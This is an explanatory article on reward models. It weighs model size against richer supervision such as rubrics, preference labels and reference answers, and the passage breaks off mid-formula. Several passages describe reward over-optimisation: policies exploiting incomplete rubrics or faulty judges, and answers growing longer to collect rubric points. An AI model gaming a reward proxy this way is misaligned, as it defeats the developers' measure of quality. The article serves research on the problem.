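# Reward Model Size Versus Rubrics and Other Supervision

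## What a reward model is and what can make up for its size

A reward model scores another model's outputs so that developers can train that model on the scores or pick its best output. Developers of language models rely on reward models because no program can check most of what people want from an answer, such as helpfulness, clarity or safety. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the usual procedure into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect people's preferences between its answers and fit a reward model to those preferences. Finally, they train the language model, called the policy, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

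A reward model's score stands in for something that nobody can measure on every answer. Researchers call the score the proxy reward and the better standard behind it, such as an expert's considered verdict, the gold reward. Training a policy too hard on the proxy leads to over-optimisation, where the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward stalls or falls. A more accurate reward model should delay this, and developers have two broad ways to get one. They can add parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts in training and the usual measure of its size, or they can improve the supervision by providing more or richer information about what makes an answer good. Extra parameters require more computation every time the reward model scores an answer, while extra supervision takes time from people or other models. Developers therefore need to know how far one can replace the other.

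### Preference pairs and judges

The commonest training data are preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, with a label for the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, turns such labels into scores. It gives each answer a score $r$ and sets the probability that a person prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ at

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

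Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so a score of 4.2 means nothing by itself. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, averaged over all pairs. A pair ordered correctly by two points adds 0.13 to this loss, while one ordered wrongly by the same margin adds 2.13. Most of the correction therefore goes to pairs in the wrong order.

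Developers usually build a reward model by adding a small layer to an existing language model. The layer converts the model's internal state at the end of the text into one number, the score. This is called a scalar reward model, and it gives no reasons for its score. Nearly all its parameters come from the language model, so in practice a larger reward model is one built on a larger language model. The larger language model has more knowledge of subjects such as medicine or law to use when it is trained on the labels.

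A judge is a language model that reads an answer, along with instructions and sometimes other material, and writes a verdict. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* describes three common arrangements: the judge compares two answers, scores one answer alone, or scores one answer with a reference answer provided. A developer can also get a graded score from a yes-or-no question. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the prompt stops just before the judge's reply, and the score is $\sigma(\log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no}))$. If the judge gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 20%, the score is 0.75. Because a judge takes ordinary text as input, a developer can supervise it by rewriting its prompt, without retraining it.

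### What the policy does with the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling. The policy writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The policy's parameters stay as they were, but the surviving answers differ from those the policy would typically give. KL divergence measures how much. For a new distribution of answers $P$ and a starting distribution $Q$,

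$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\left[\log P(y) - \log Q(y)\right],$$

which is zero when the two are identical and grows as the new distribution favours answers that the old one rarely gave. For best-of-N the divergence is at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$. That comes to 0.64 for four answers, 1.8 for sixteen and 5.9 for a thousand. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares this expression with the exact divergence, which can level off well below it. If the best possible answer already has a one-in-ten chance of appearing, for instance, the divergence can never exceed log 10, or 2.3, however many answers the policy writes.

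Reinforcement learning changes the policy's parameters and can move it much further. To hold it back, developers have the policy maximise the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model. Lambert derives the policy that would solve this problem exactly:

$$\pi_\star(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The exponential has an uncomfortable consequence for anyone with an imperfect reward model. If the score of some answer is too high by 0.3 and $\beta$ is 0.1, that answer becomes about twenty times likelier, relative to the others, than it ought to be. A larger $\beta$ shrinks the damage and also shrinks what the policy can learn.

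*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) compares reinforcement learning with best-of-N sampling at the same limit on divergence, $\Delta$, by setting N to $e^{\Delta}$. At a limit of 10, best-of-N sampling needs about 22,000 answers per prompt, which is impractical for most purposes. Reinforcement learning can therefore optimize against a reward model to a degree that best-of-N sampling rarely reaches.

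Many experiments with rubrics use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and GRPO adjusts each answer's reward by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely. GRPO doesn't need a separate model to predict the expected reward.

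### Kinds of supervision

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) published about 20,000 medical prompts with rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards*, and one of the prompts can illustrate the whole range of supervision. A 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kg has severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood, and the task is to work out how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 because correcting the whole deficit quickly can cause complications.

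Suppose a policy writes two answers. Answer A calculates the 780 mEq step by step and recommends giving all of it. Answer B recommends about 150 mEq and explains why a partial correction is safer, but shows no formula or calculation. The table lists what a reward model might receive, roughly in order of how much each item conveys about this case.

| Supervision | What it might look like here | What the reward model must still work out |
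|---|---|---|
| Preference label | B is better than A | Why, and by how much |
| Ratings on several attributes | A: correctness 2, clarity 4. B: correctness 4, clarity 3 | Which statements gained or lost the points |
| Reference answer | A full model answer recommending about 150 mEq | Which parts are essential, and which other answers would do as well |
| Written critique | "A calculates the deficit properly, then corrects all of it at once" | How the remark applies to other answers |
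| General rule | "Prefer the answer that is safer for the patient" | What is safe in this case |
| Rubric for this prompt | Seven weighted criteria, among them the dose | Whether the answer meets each criterion |

A binary preference label carries at most one bit of information, even when the annotator could have given more detail. Lambert recounts that some early projects recorded preferences on an eight-point scale, then reduced them to better or worse for training. Meta's Llama 2 team kept some of the detail by training the reward model to separate the scores of two responses by more when annotators had reported a larger difference in quality. The team dropped this method for Llama 3 after seeing its benefit diminish with scale, which weakly suggests that detailed labels may help less as systems grow.

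Rating attributes separately distinguishes correctness from clarity, but Wolfe points out that collecting preferences for each criterion would require more data and a separate reward model for each one. A reference answer provides far more information because it contains the facts themselves. However, good answers to an open question can differ greatly, so the judge has to decide which differences matter. A critique identifies the fault directly, but it applies to a single answer that the policy will probably never write again in exactly the same form.

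General rules are hard to place in this order because they apply to every prompt but don't by themselves determine which answer is better. The best-known example is Constitutional AI, the method that Anthropic uses for its Claude models. A language model compares two answers using a principle from a written list, and its choices become preference pairs. A sentence or two of human text can therefore supervise any number of comparisons, provided the model has learned enough to apply it. In the bicarbonate case, the model would need to have learned that the textbook total is a dangerous dose.

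With a rubric written for the particular prompt, the judge no longer has to supply the relevant facts itself. Gunjal and colleagues asked a language model to use the reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, each checkable without outside knowledge and labeled essential, important, optional or pitfall. The model wrote an average of 7.5 criteria per prompt. Given such a rubric, a judge that knows little about acidosis only has to check whether the answer recommends about 150 mEq. Checking for a stated fact takes less knowledge than supplying it, which is the main reason to think that supervision could replace parameters. But a rubric cannot replace the reading comprehension needed for other criteria, such as whether an answer really explains the case for a partial correction.

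### From rubric to reward

The standard formula adds up the weights of the criteria that an answer meets and divides by the total weight:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if answer $y$ to prompt $x$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not. Four of the seven criteria for the bicarbonate question, with their published weights, give the following result.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
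|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the bicarbonate formula | 5 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the correction is only partial | 4 | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation step by step | 3 | Yes | No |
| Reward | 17 in all | 8/17 = 0.47 | 9/17 = 0.53 |

A single preference label would have reduced the eight verdicts to one, that B is better. It would have left out that A had the right formula, that B showed no working, and that each answer had what the other lacked. A scalar reward model trained on the label needs many other pairs to learn whether B won because of its dose, its explanation or its brevity. If shorter answers happen to win often in the data, the model may learn to reward brevity.

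The comparison also shows a weakness of the rubric. Answer A recommends five times the safe dose, and a clinician would presumably rate it far below B, yet the two rewards differ by only 0.06. In their own training runs with this formula, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the numerical weights with 1.0 for an essential criterion and 0.7 for an important one. With those weights, both answers earn 1.7 out of 3.4, so GRPO would not favour either. The full rubric includes a pitfall criterion about overcorrection that would break the tie in B's favour, but the problem is general. When criteria are summed, easy ones can make up for a missed critical one, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls compensation. The policy also receives only the total, and in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) object that this number doesn't directly show which criterion earned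 the reward.

Developers have tried several fixes. Some give faults negative weights, leave those weights out of the denominator and clip the result to between 0 and 1. Others replace the plain sum. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), a survey of rubric reward models, describes systems that give no reward unless the answer meets every criterion, and one that checks the reasoning only after the answer passes a factual check.

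The main alternative is to show the judge the whole rubric and ask for one overall score. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation and the weighted sum explicit aggregation. They used a scale of 1 to 10 and rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses the same approach. A judge that gives one score can treat the dose in Answer A as disqualifying, whatever else the answer gets right, but the developer can no longer see or set how much each criterion counted.

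The choice of how to combine verdicts hardly matters, according to *From Structure to Validity* (2026), which held the criteria and verdicts fixed and changed only the way of combining them. Neither weights nor a hierarchy of criteria improved accuracy consistently, and one of the few gains was 0.27 percentage points. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical language model, reports very different results. The model's developers trained with each method for 200 steps and tested the results on two versions of HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians.

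| KMed-31B after 200 steps | Weighted sum | One overall score |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard, raw | 56.19 | 50.50 |
| HealthBench Hard, adjusted for length | 3.82 | 31.94 |
| HealthBench Professional, raw | 68.30 | 64.07 |
| HealthBench Professional, adjusted for length | 44.57 | 53.45 |

Under the weighted sum, the final answers grew to about twice the length, probably because meeting each further criterion still raised the reward, whereas a judge giving one overall score stops raising it once the answer seems good enough. The two findings are compatible. *From Structure to Validity* compared different ways of summing the same verdicts on existing answers. In the KMed runs, the judge's task itself changed, and the policy had 200 steps to adapt to the reward.

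Checking criteria one at a time also takes a lot of compute. *MatrixReward* (2026) tested an intermediate arrangement, in which the judge receives the whole rubric at once but still returns a verdict on each criterion. This cut the number of judge calls for each group of answers from 112 to 28 and the text the judge had to process by 74%, but lowered the average benchmark score by 0.79 points.

### Three sizes and two points of entry

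A rubric system can contain three models of different sizes, so the claim that a rubric lets a small model do a large model's work needs care. The rubric writer produces the criteria, the judge applies them, and the policy learns from the result. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics help small judges most. In their experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote the rubrics, the smaller GPT-4o-mini judged, and the policy was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. *OpenRubrics* (2025) trains a separate writer and judge from the same 8-billion-parameter model. Motwani and colleagues use a frozen copy of the policy as the judge.

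When a large model writes the rubrics that a small judge applies, the system still depends on the large model's parameters but uses them less often. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt, so with an average of 7.5 criteria per rubric, checking each criterion separately takes 120 verdicts for every rubric written. Putting the large model's knowledge into the rubric once, instead of running the large model for every verdict, can save a lot of compute, but the developer needs access to a strong model or a human expert to write the rubrics.

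Experiments that change the size of both the writer and the judge are also hard to interpret. Motwani and colleagues had a model write several stories and choose the best by comparing them in pairs. The chosen stories beat the model's typical story, and the gain was larger for a model with 8 billion parameters than for one with 4 billion. This is good evidence that models can recognise better work than they usually produce, but it doesn't isolate the value of a larger judge, because the larger model also wrote the stories it judged.

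The rubric and the judge can also fail separately. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, notes that policies exploit both incomplete rubrics and faulty verdicts. A larger judge that applies the rubric faithfully still won't penalise errors the rubric omits. Making the rubric more complete also helps little if the judge misreads the answer.

A reward model can receive supervision in training or in its prompt. Preference labels change the model's parameters during training, and the model then has to generalise from them to new prompts. A rubric or reference answer usually goes in the reward model's prompt and leaves the parameters unchanged, and every prompt the policy trains on needs one. Some systems use both kinds of supervision. OpenRubrics derives rubrics from the contrast between preferred and rejected answers, discards those that fail to reproduce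 the original preference, and trains a rubric writer and a judge on the rest. The trained judge still receives a rubric with each new prompt.

Let $A(n, s)$ be judge accuracy, the rate at which a reward model with $n$ parameters and supervision $s$ agrees with reference labels on a fixed set of answers. If a smaller model with $n'$ parameters and better supervision $s'$ is equally accurate, so that $A(n', s') = A(n, s)$, then the better supervision has replaced $n - n'$ parameters at that level of accuracy. For example, if a rubric let a judge with 7 billion parameters match one with 70 billion, the rubric would have replaced 63 billion parameters, a tenfold reduction in size. The same definition applies if we measure the quality of the final policy instead of judge accuracy, provided that the policy's starting point, the prompts and the amount of training stay the same.

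The two versions may give different numbers, because judge accuracy is an average over answers already collected, while a policy in training moves towards whatever answers the reward model overrates, including kinds that may be missing from the collection. There may also be no finite number in either version. If nobody has told the model which of two acceptable treatments a particular hospital prefers, adding parameters won't supply that information. A rubric also won't help a judge that can't tell whether an answer meets the criteria.

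## Fitted curves: how accuracy rises with parameters and with preference labels

The easiest kind of supervision to vary is the number of preference pairs, because researchers can train the same reward model on 10,000 pairs, then on 20,000, and so on. If they also vary the model's size, they can fit a curve to the results and work out an exchange rate. Suppose judge accuracy rises by $a$ points each time the parameters double and by $b$ points each time the labels double. Doubling the labels then has the same effect as multiplying the parameters by

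$$2^{\,b/a}.$$

If $a$ and $b$ are equal, doubling the labels can substitute for doubling the parameters. This assumes that $a$ and $b$ are constant across the range of model sizes and datasets, but most of the evidence since 2020 suggests they aren't.

### Two early measurements

The first measurements are now mainly of historical interest, because they used language models far weaker than current ones. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained seven scalar reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, to judge short summaries of Reddit posts. The training sets held between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons by paid labellers. Each doubling of the labels added about 1.1 points to accuracy on held-out comparisons, and each doubling of the parameters added about 1.8. At those rates, doubling the labels improved accuracy only as much as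 increasing the parameters 1.5 times. Over the full range of the experiment, the extra labels added about 3 points and the extra parameters about 11.

Two years later, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked whether Anthropic should spend money on more labels or on larger reward models. Crowdworkers had chatted with a language model and picked the more helpful of two replies at each turn. The researchers trained models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on these choices and fitted

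$$A \approx 0.72 + 0.015 \log d + 0.007 \log p,$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $d$ is the number of comparisons divided by 80,000, and $p$ is the number of parameters divided by 100 billion. They don't give the base of the logarithm, but the exchange rate is the same for any base. Doubling the labels is worth $2^{0.015/0.007}$, or about 4.4 times the parameters.

The gap between 1.5 and 4.4 matters a lot to a developer who wants to replace a reward model with one a tenth of its size and make up the lost accuracy with more labels. The developer would need about 3 times as many labels according to Bai and colleagues' formula, but about 43 times as many according to Stiennon and colleagues' averages, which is far beyond the range they tested. If the logarithm in the formula is a natural one, the two teams' results are close for the gain from doubling the labels (1.0 and 1.1 points) but differ for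 the gain from doubling the parameters (0.5 and 1.8 points).

Two differences could explain this. Anthropic's models had already trained on comparisons from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, which may have narrowed the gap in knowledge between the small models and the large ones. Anthropic's labels were also noisier. Its researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time, while the people who labelled summaries agreed with the researchers who hired them 77% of the time.

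Bai and colleagues also trained their models on the summary comparisons, but the formula did not fit those results. Accuracy changed abruptly between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, perhaps because a model with 6 billion parameters had written the summaries. An average gain of 1.8 points per doubling may therefore include some doublings that added little accuracy and others that added a lot.

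Larger reward models were also better at learning from two conflicting sets of comparisons, a benefit that accuracy on a single dataset doesn't measure. Anthropic had a second set of comparisons, about harmful replies, that conflicted with the helpfulness set. When the researchers gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times their normal weight, the error rate on helpfulness rose by 7.4% in the smallest model and by only 1.5% in the largest.

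### More labels or better labels

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) compared four public datasets, including Anthropic's, by training reward models with 350 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on samples of different sizes. The gain in accuracy from doubling the labels, measured on held-out pairs from the same dataset, varied by dataset and was largest for PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, at 2.4 to 4.7 points. The 7-billion-parameter models gained less from each doubling than the smaller ones did, whereas the Anthropic formula gives the same gain at every size.

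More training data often failed to improve accuracy on RewardBench, a public benchmark of chat, safety and reasoning pairs, and sometimes lowered it. The subject of the labels evidently mattered more than their number. Training on 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF gave better results than training on 140,000 from Anthropic's dataset. UltraFeedback, in which language models both wrote and ranked the answers, gave the highest chat accuracy at every sample size.

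Shen and colleagues also compared training on pairs whose two answers differed clearly in content with training on random samples of the same size. The clearer pairs often made the 350-million-parameter model more accurate, while models with a billion parameters or more did about equally well with either. Careful selection can apparently make up for some of the smallest model's lack of parameters.

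The same researchers then corrupted the labels by swapping the winner and the loser in a random share of pairs. With 30% of labels swapped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, which the researchers regard as robust. But 79% of a best accuracy of 70%, for example, would be only about 55%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

Random swaps still do less damage than one might expect, because they shrink the difference between scores without reversing it. If people prefer one answer 90% of the time, swapping 30% of the labels lowers the figure to 66%. The gap between the two Bradley-Terry scores falls from 2.2 to about 0.7, but the better answer still scores higher. Shen and colleagues saw this shrinkage in their models, whose predicted probabilities moved closer to 50% as the noise increased. Accuracy doesn't reflect the shrinkage because it depends only on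 which score is higher. In this example, the better answer's lead in the share of labels also falls to 40% of what it was, so averaging out the noise takes roughly $1/0.4^2$, or six, times as many labels.

Real annotators don't make mistakes at random, since close calls are harder than obvious ones. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, simulated this by using an existing reward model as the annotator. It labelled a pair correctly with probability

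$$\sigma(\beta\,\Delta r),$$

where $\Delta r$ is the difference in gold reward between the two answers and $\beta$ is the annotator's skill. The researchers first held the number of labels at 40,000 and varied the skill so that between 5% and 38% of labels were wrong. They then held the skill constant and varied the number of labels from 5,000 to 40,000. To score each reward model, they let it pick the best of 500 answers and measured the gold reward of its choice.

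Performance fell as the share of wrong labels rose, by an amount that depended on the training method. The usual Bradley-Terry method worked best when fewer than about 10% of labels were wrong. Above that, a classifier trained to predict whether each answer had won or lost, without comparing it to the other answer, performed better. The classifier also improved more steadily as labels were added.

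In the formula, only the product of skill and difference matters, so a developer can get cleaner labels from the same annotators by showing them answers that are further apart. When Sun and colleagues generated ten answers to each prompt and paired the two in the middle of the ranking, the resulting reward models often failed to pick better answers than the base model gave. Pairing the best answer with the worst largely solved the problem. Choosing such pairs requires a good reward model to begin with, but comparing answers to different prompts brought some of the same benefit. All the reward models in these experiments were small neural networks or sets of decision trees that read a fixed numerical summary of the text, so the results concern only labels and don't show how parameters trade off against them.

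### Fifteen million forum votes

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, greatly extended the range of both parameters and preference labels. The team, at Alibaba's Qwen group, collected 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and treated the answer with more net votes from ordinary users as the better one. The reward models had 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters and all came from the Qwen2.5 family, so differences between model generations don't confuse the comparison.

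The choice of forum affected accuracy even when model size and the number of training pairs were fixed. With 800,000 pairs from each source, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 76.7 on one benchmark after training on StackExchange, 66.1 after Quora and 59.5 after Reddit. Training on votes from StackExchange's mathematics site alone worked almost as well as training on votes from the whole network, even on tests that had little to do with mathematics.

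The effect of training on more votes depended on the size of the model and on what the test measured. On test sets containing answers with a planted error, or well-written answers to the wrong question, the test loss fell steadily with more votes at every model size. Six other tests measured whether a model could pick the correct one of two answers in subjects such as coding, mathematics and science. On these, the smallest model gained nothing from more votes. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two tests and got worse on some of the harder ones, while the largest model improved on all six.

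On tests of taste, where the labels record what people or GPT-4 preferred, more votes didn't help at any size, and the largest model did no better than the middle one. Wang and colleagues trace part of this to style. Early in training, their model was right 82% of the time when voters had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% when they had preferred the shorter one. Further training raised the 57% figure without lowering the 82% figure. But as the model lost its bias towards longer answers, it disagreed more with annotators who had that bias. After a correction for length and formatting, the largest model beat the middle one on most of these tests, but more votes still didn't help.

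The researchers also fine-tuned the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models on smaller collections of preference pairs, with and without training on the forum votes first, which allows a direct comparison of model size with preference labels. The table gives style-corrected accuracy after fine-tuning on HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs from trained annotators) or RLHFlow (a public collection of about 800,000 pairs).

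| Test | 7B, 7,000 pairs | 7B, votes first, then 7,000 pairs | 7B, 800,000 pairs | 72B, 7,000 pairs | 72B, 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human votes in Chatbot Arena | 63.3 | 64.9 | 66.2 | 64.8 | 68.1 |
| Planted flaws (OffsetBias) | 78.9 | 86.6 | 83.4 | 83.1 | 87.9 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 71.0 | 71.6 | 79.0 | 69.9 | 79.4 |
| Coding (MBPP-Plus) | 72.2 | 73.6 | 75.1 | 70.5 | 82.3 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 63.6 | 66.5 | 68.0 | 70.2 | 79.0 |

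In mathematics, the larger collection raised the smaller model's score by about 8 points, while a tenfold increase in model size didn't help. In knowledge, the small model with 800,000 pairs still scored below the large model with 7,000, so size mattered more than labels. For planted flaws, the forum votes alone more than made up for the difference in model size. The two collections differ in content as well as number, so these effects aren't due to quantity alone, but no single conversion rate between labels and parameters could fit all five rows.

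The table also seems at odds with the finding that large models gain less from labels. In coding, moving from the smaller collection to the larger one added about 3 points to the 7-billion-parameter model and 12 to the 72-billion-parameter one. In knowledge, it added 4 and 9. Shen and colleagues measured accuracy on pairs that resembled the training data, where a capable model may have little left to learn. When a test requires knowledge from outside that data, labels seem to help partly by teaching the model to use knowledge it already has, and a larger model has more of it to use.

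### Small models and curated pairs

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for labels over parameters. They gathered 40 million existing preference pairs from public sources, kept 26 million after checking, and trained eight scalar reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

Curation had two stages. In the first, human annotators verified a small set of pairs, using search engines and other tools when needed. Language models then labelled more pairs, with similar human-verified examples in their prompts. A reward model was trained on these labels, and its mistakes determined which pairs to label next. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs. In the second stage, reward models and language models checked the remaining millions of pairs without human help.

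Accuracy kept rising as the researchers added checked preference pairs, but adding 12 million unchecked pairs didn't improve on the model they started from. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 pairs from an early version of the dataset beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. In a separate test of a single round, filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points to the average benchmark score, and filtering by people added 2.3. Many of the rejected pairs were labelled the wrong way round, and reversing them gave a further improvement.

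Liu and colleagues point out that their 1.7-billion-parameter model beat that 70-billion-parameter model on average. The table lists each reward model's base language model and its average score on seven benchmarks.

| Reward model | Built on | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Qwen3, 1.7B | 75.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Qwen3, 8B | 79.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Llama 3.2, 1B | 72.3 |
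| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Llama 3.2, 3B | 77.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Llama 3.1, 8B | 85.8 |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2 (about 80,000 pairs) | Llama 3.1, 8B | 69.1 |
| INF-ORM | Llama 3.1, 70B | 73.8 |

The headline comparison is between base models of different generations. Qwen3 is newer than Llama 3.1, and a newer small model may have knowledge that an older one of the same size lacks. The table allows a fairer comparison with two rivals from the new model's base family. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model scored 16.7 points higher than its predecessor, which had the same base and far fewer pairs, and 12 points higher than the 70-billion-parameter model from its own generation. Better data therefore made up for a large difference in size on these benchmarks, though the factor is nearer 9 than the 41 that the headline implies.

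The choice of base model also had a large effect. With the same 26 million pairs and 8 billion parameters, the version built on Llama 3.1 scored 6.5 points higher than the one built on Qwen3. Going from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters within Qwen3 added 4.1 points. An exchange rate that counts parameters but ignores the base model can therefore miss an effect larger than the one it measures.

The averages also hide the small models' weaknesses. On the factual questions in the second version of RewardBench, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 65.8 and the older 70-billion-parameter one scored 74.1. The small model made up the difference elsewhere, for example on a benchmark that pairs a plain correct answer with a wrong one that has more elaborate formatting. The older large models did badly on these pairs. One with 340 billion parameters got 56.1% right, about the same as the smallest Skywork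 model, which has 0.6 billion, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama version got 86.5%. As with the forum votes, labels were better at correcting a bias than at adding factual knowledge.

Size still mattered after curation. Among the Qwen3 versions, the average score rose by about 2 points with each doubling of parameters. Liu and colleagues expect that a 70-billion-parameter model trained on their pairs would have scored higher still, but they didn't train one because of the expense. Their result is good evidence that a small model with good data can beat a large one with poor data. It doesn't show how many more labels, if any, the small model would need to match a large one trained on the same data.

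### When the kind of supervision changes

All these fits measure supervision by the number of labels. The fitted constant includes the effects of what the annotators knew and what information they had when they chose. Bai and colleagues noticed that their crowdworkers often preferred replies with web addresses that didn't work, presumably because few of them clicked on the links. Ten times as many labels from the same workers would teach a reward model the same mistake more firmly, and its measured accuracy would go up because the held-out labels contain the mistake too.

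Liu and colleagues kept the same annotators but changed the information they had. The annotators labelled three comparable sets of pairs, and the researchers added each set to the training data of a reward model that scored 71.0.

| What annotators had besides the conversation and the two answers | Score after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.4 |
| Notes from a language model, including criteria for judging that pair | 72.1 |
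| The same notes, plus search engines and other tools | 74.2 |

The criteria resemble a rubric, except that they guide the person labeling the pairs instead of the judge that scores the answer. They added 0.7 points, which is hard to distinguish from chance because the three sets of pairs could differ by up to 0.6 points on their own. The 2.1-point gain from the tools is more convincing. A curve based only on parameters and label counts would not have predicted either gain.

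*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) changed the supervision more drastically. Its reward models, called POLAR, have 1.8 and 7 billion parameters and score an answer by comparing it with a reference answer. First, the model receives three continuations of a text, two from one language model and the third from another, and learns to give the pair from the same model the higher score. This stage needs no human labels, so the researchers could train the larger model on 3.6 trillion tokens (fragments of words). Company staff then ranked three answers to each of about 150,000 prompts, a hundredth of the number of pairs used to train WorldPM.

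The first stage produces a very regular curve. Across five trial models with between 50 million and 1 billion parameters, the loss followed

$$L = 0.9\,N^{-0.0425},$$

so each doubling of the parameters $N$ cut it by about 3%. But this loss measures how well a model can tell language models apart. Human preferences don't enter into it, and the curve gives no exchange rate between parameters and labels.

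On preference tests, the 7-billion-parameter POLAR model beat a 72-billion-parameter WorldPM model by 5.8 points on average. On questions about science and technology, it reached 81.0%, against 54.8% for the best conventional reward model. The comparison is uneven because POLAR always has the top-ranked answer as its reference and only has to choose between the next two. Scoring answers only by their similarity to the reference, using a general text-embedding model from OpenAI, gave 72.9% on the same questions, so much of POLAR's advantage there must come from the reference. Conventional reward models couldn't use the reference. Skywork's older 27-billion-parameter model averaged 72.4% without one and 70.6% with one in its prompt.

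Dou and colleagues separated the effects of the ingredients by training a policy, InternLM3-8B, against different versions of the reward model. The policy averaged 56.5 on 20 benchmarks before this training, and the table gives its average afterward.

| What the reward model had | 1.8B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Human rankings only | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| Human rankings and a reference answer | 59.5 | 60.8 |
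| Human rankings, a reference answer and the first stage of training | 62.6 | 63.2 |

With a reference answer, the small reward model did almost as well as a model four times its size without a reference answer. The benefit of size also shrank as the supervision became richer, from 2.1 points in the first row to 0.6 in the last. This pattern may not be general. With Llama 3.1 as the policy, training with the larger POLAR model gave a score 3.6 points higher than training with the smaller one, although the two reward models had scored about the same on preference tests. Similar accuracy on fixed pairs evidently doesn't guarantee similar results in training, where over-optimisation can also affect the outcome.

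References have their own weakness, because a correct answer can score poorly when it differs from the reference. In one published example, the question was how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". An answer identical to the reference scored 0.7, and a short rewording of it scored −1.3. An answer that spelled out the word and correctly counted three scored −6.5, and one that stated two scored −9.5. The correct answers all scored above the wrong one, but the one that showed its working scored about 7 points below the reference answer, compared with about 10 for the wrong answer.

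GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and two DeepSeek models supplied the reference answers for policy training, covering 1.25 million prompts between them. Training the InternLM policy to imitate those answers directly left its average at 56.4, so the small reward model added something that the references alone did not. But each score the reward model gave depended on an answer from one of those stronger models.

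## Theory and simulated annotators: how much optimisation a body of labels can support

To measure over-optimisation, researchers need gold rewards for a great many answers at every stage of optimisation, and collecting that many human judgements would be too expensive. They often use a large reward model in place of human annotators, treating its scores as the gold reward and training smaller reward models on its preferences.

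### Gold reward rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), working at OpenAI, set the pattern for these experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold model, with 6 billion parameters, compared pairs of answers from a policy with 1.2 billion parameters and always preferred the one it scored higher. They trained proxies of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised the policy against each proxy, by best-of-N sampling and by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold reward. All the models belonged to the GPT-3 generation, so the numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

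One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34.

Averaged over many prompts, the gold reward rose and then fell along smooth curves. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curves are

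$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

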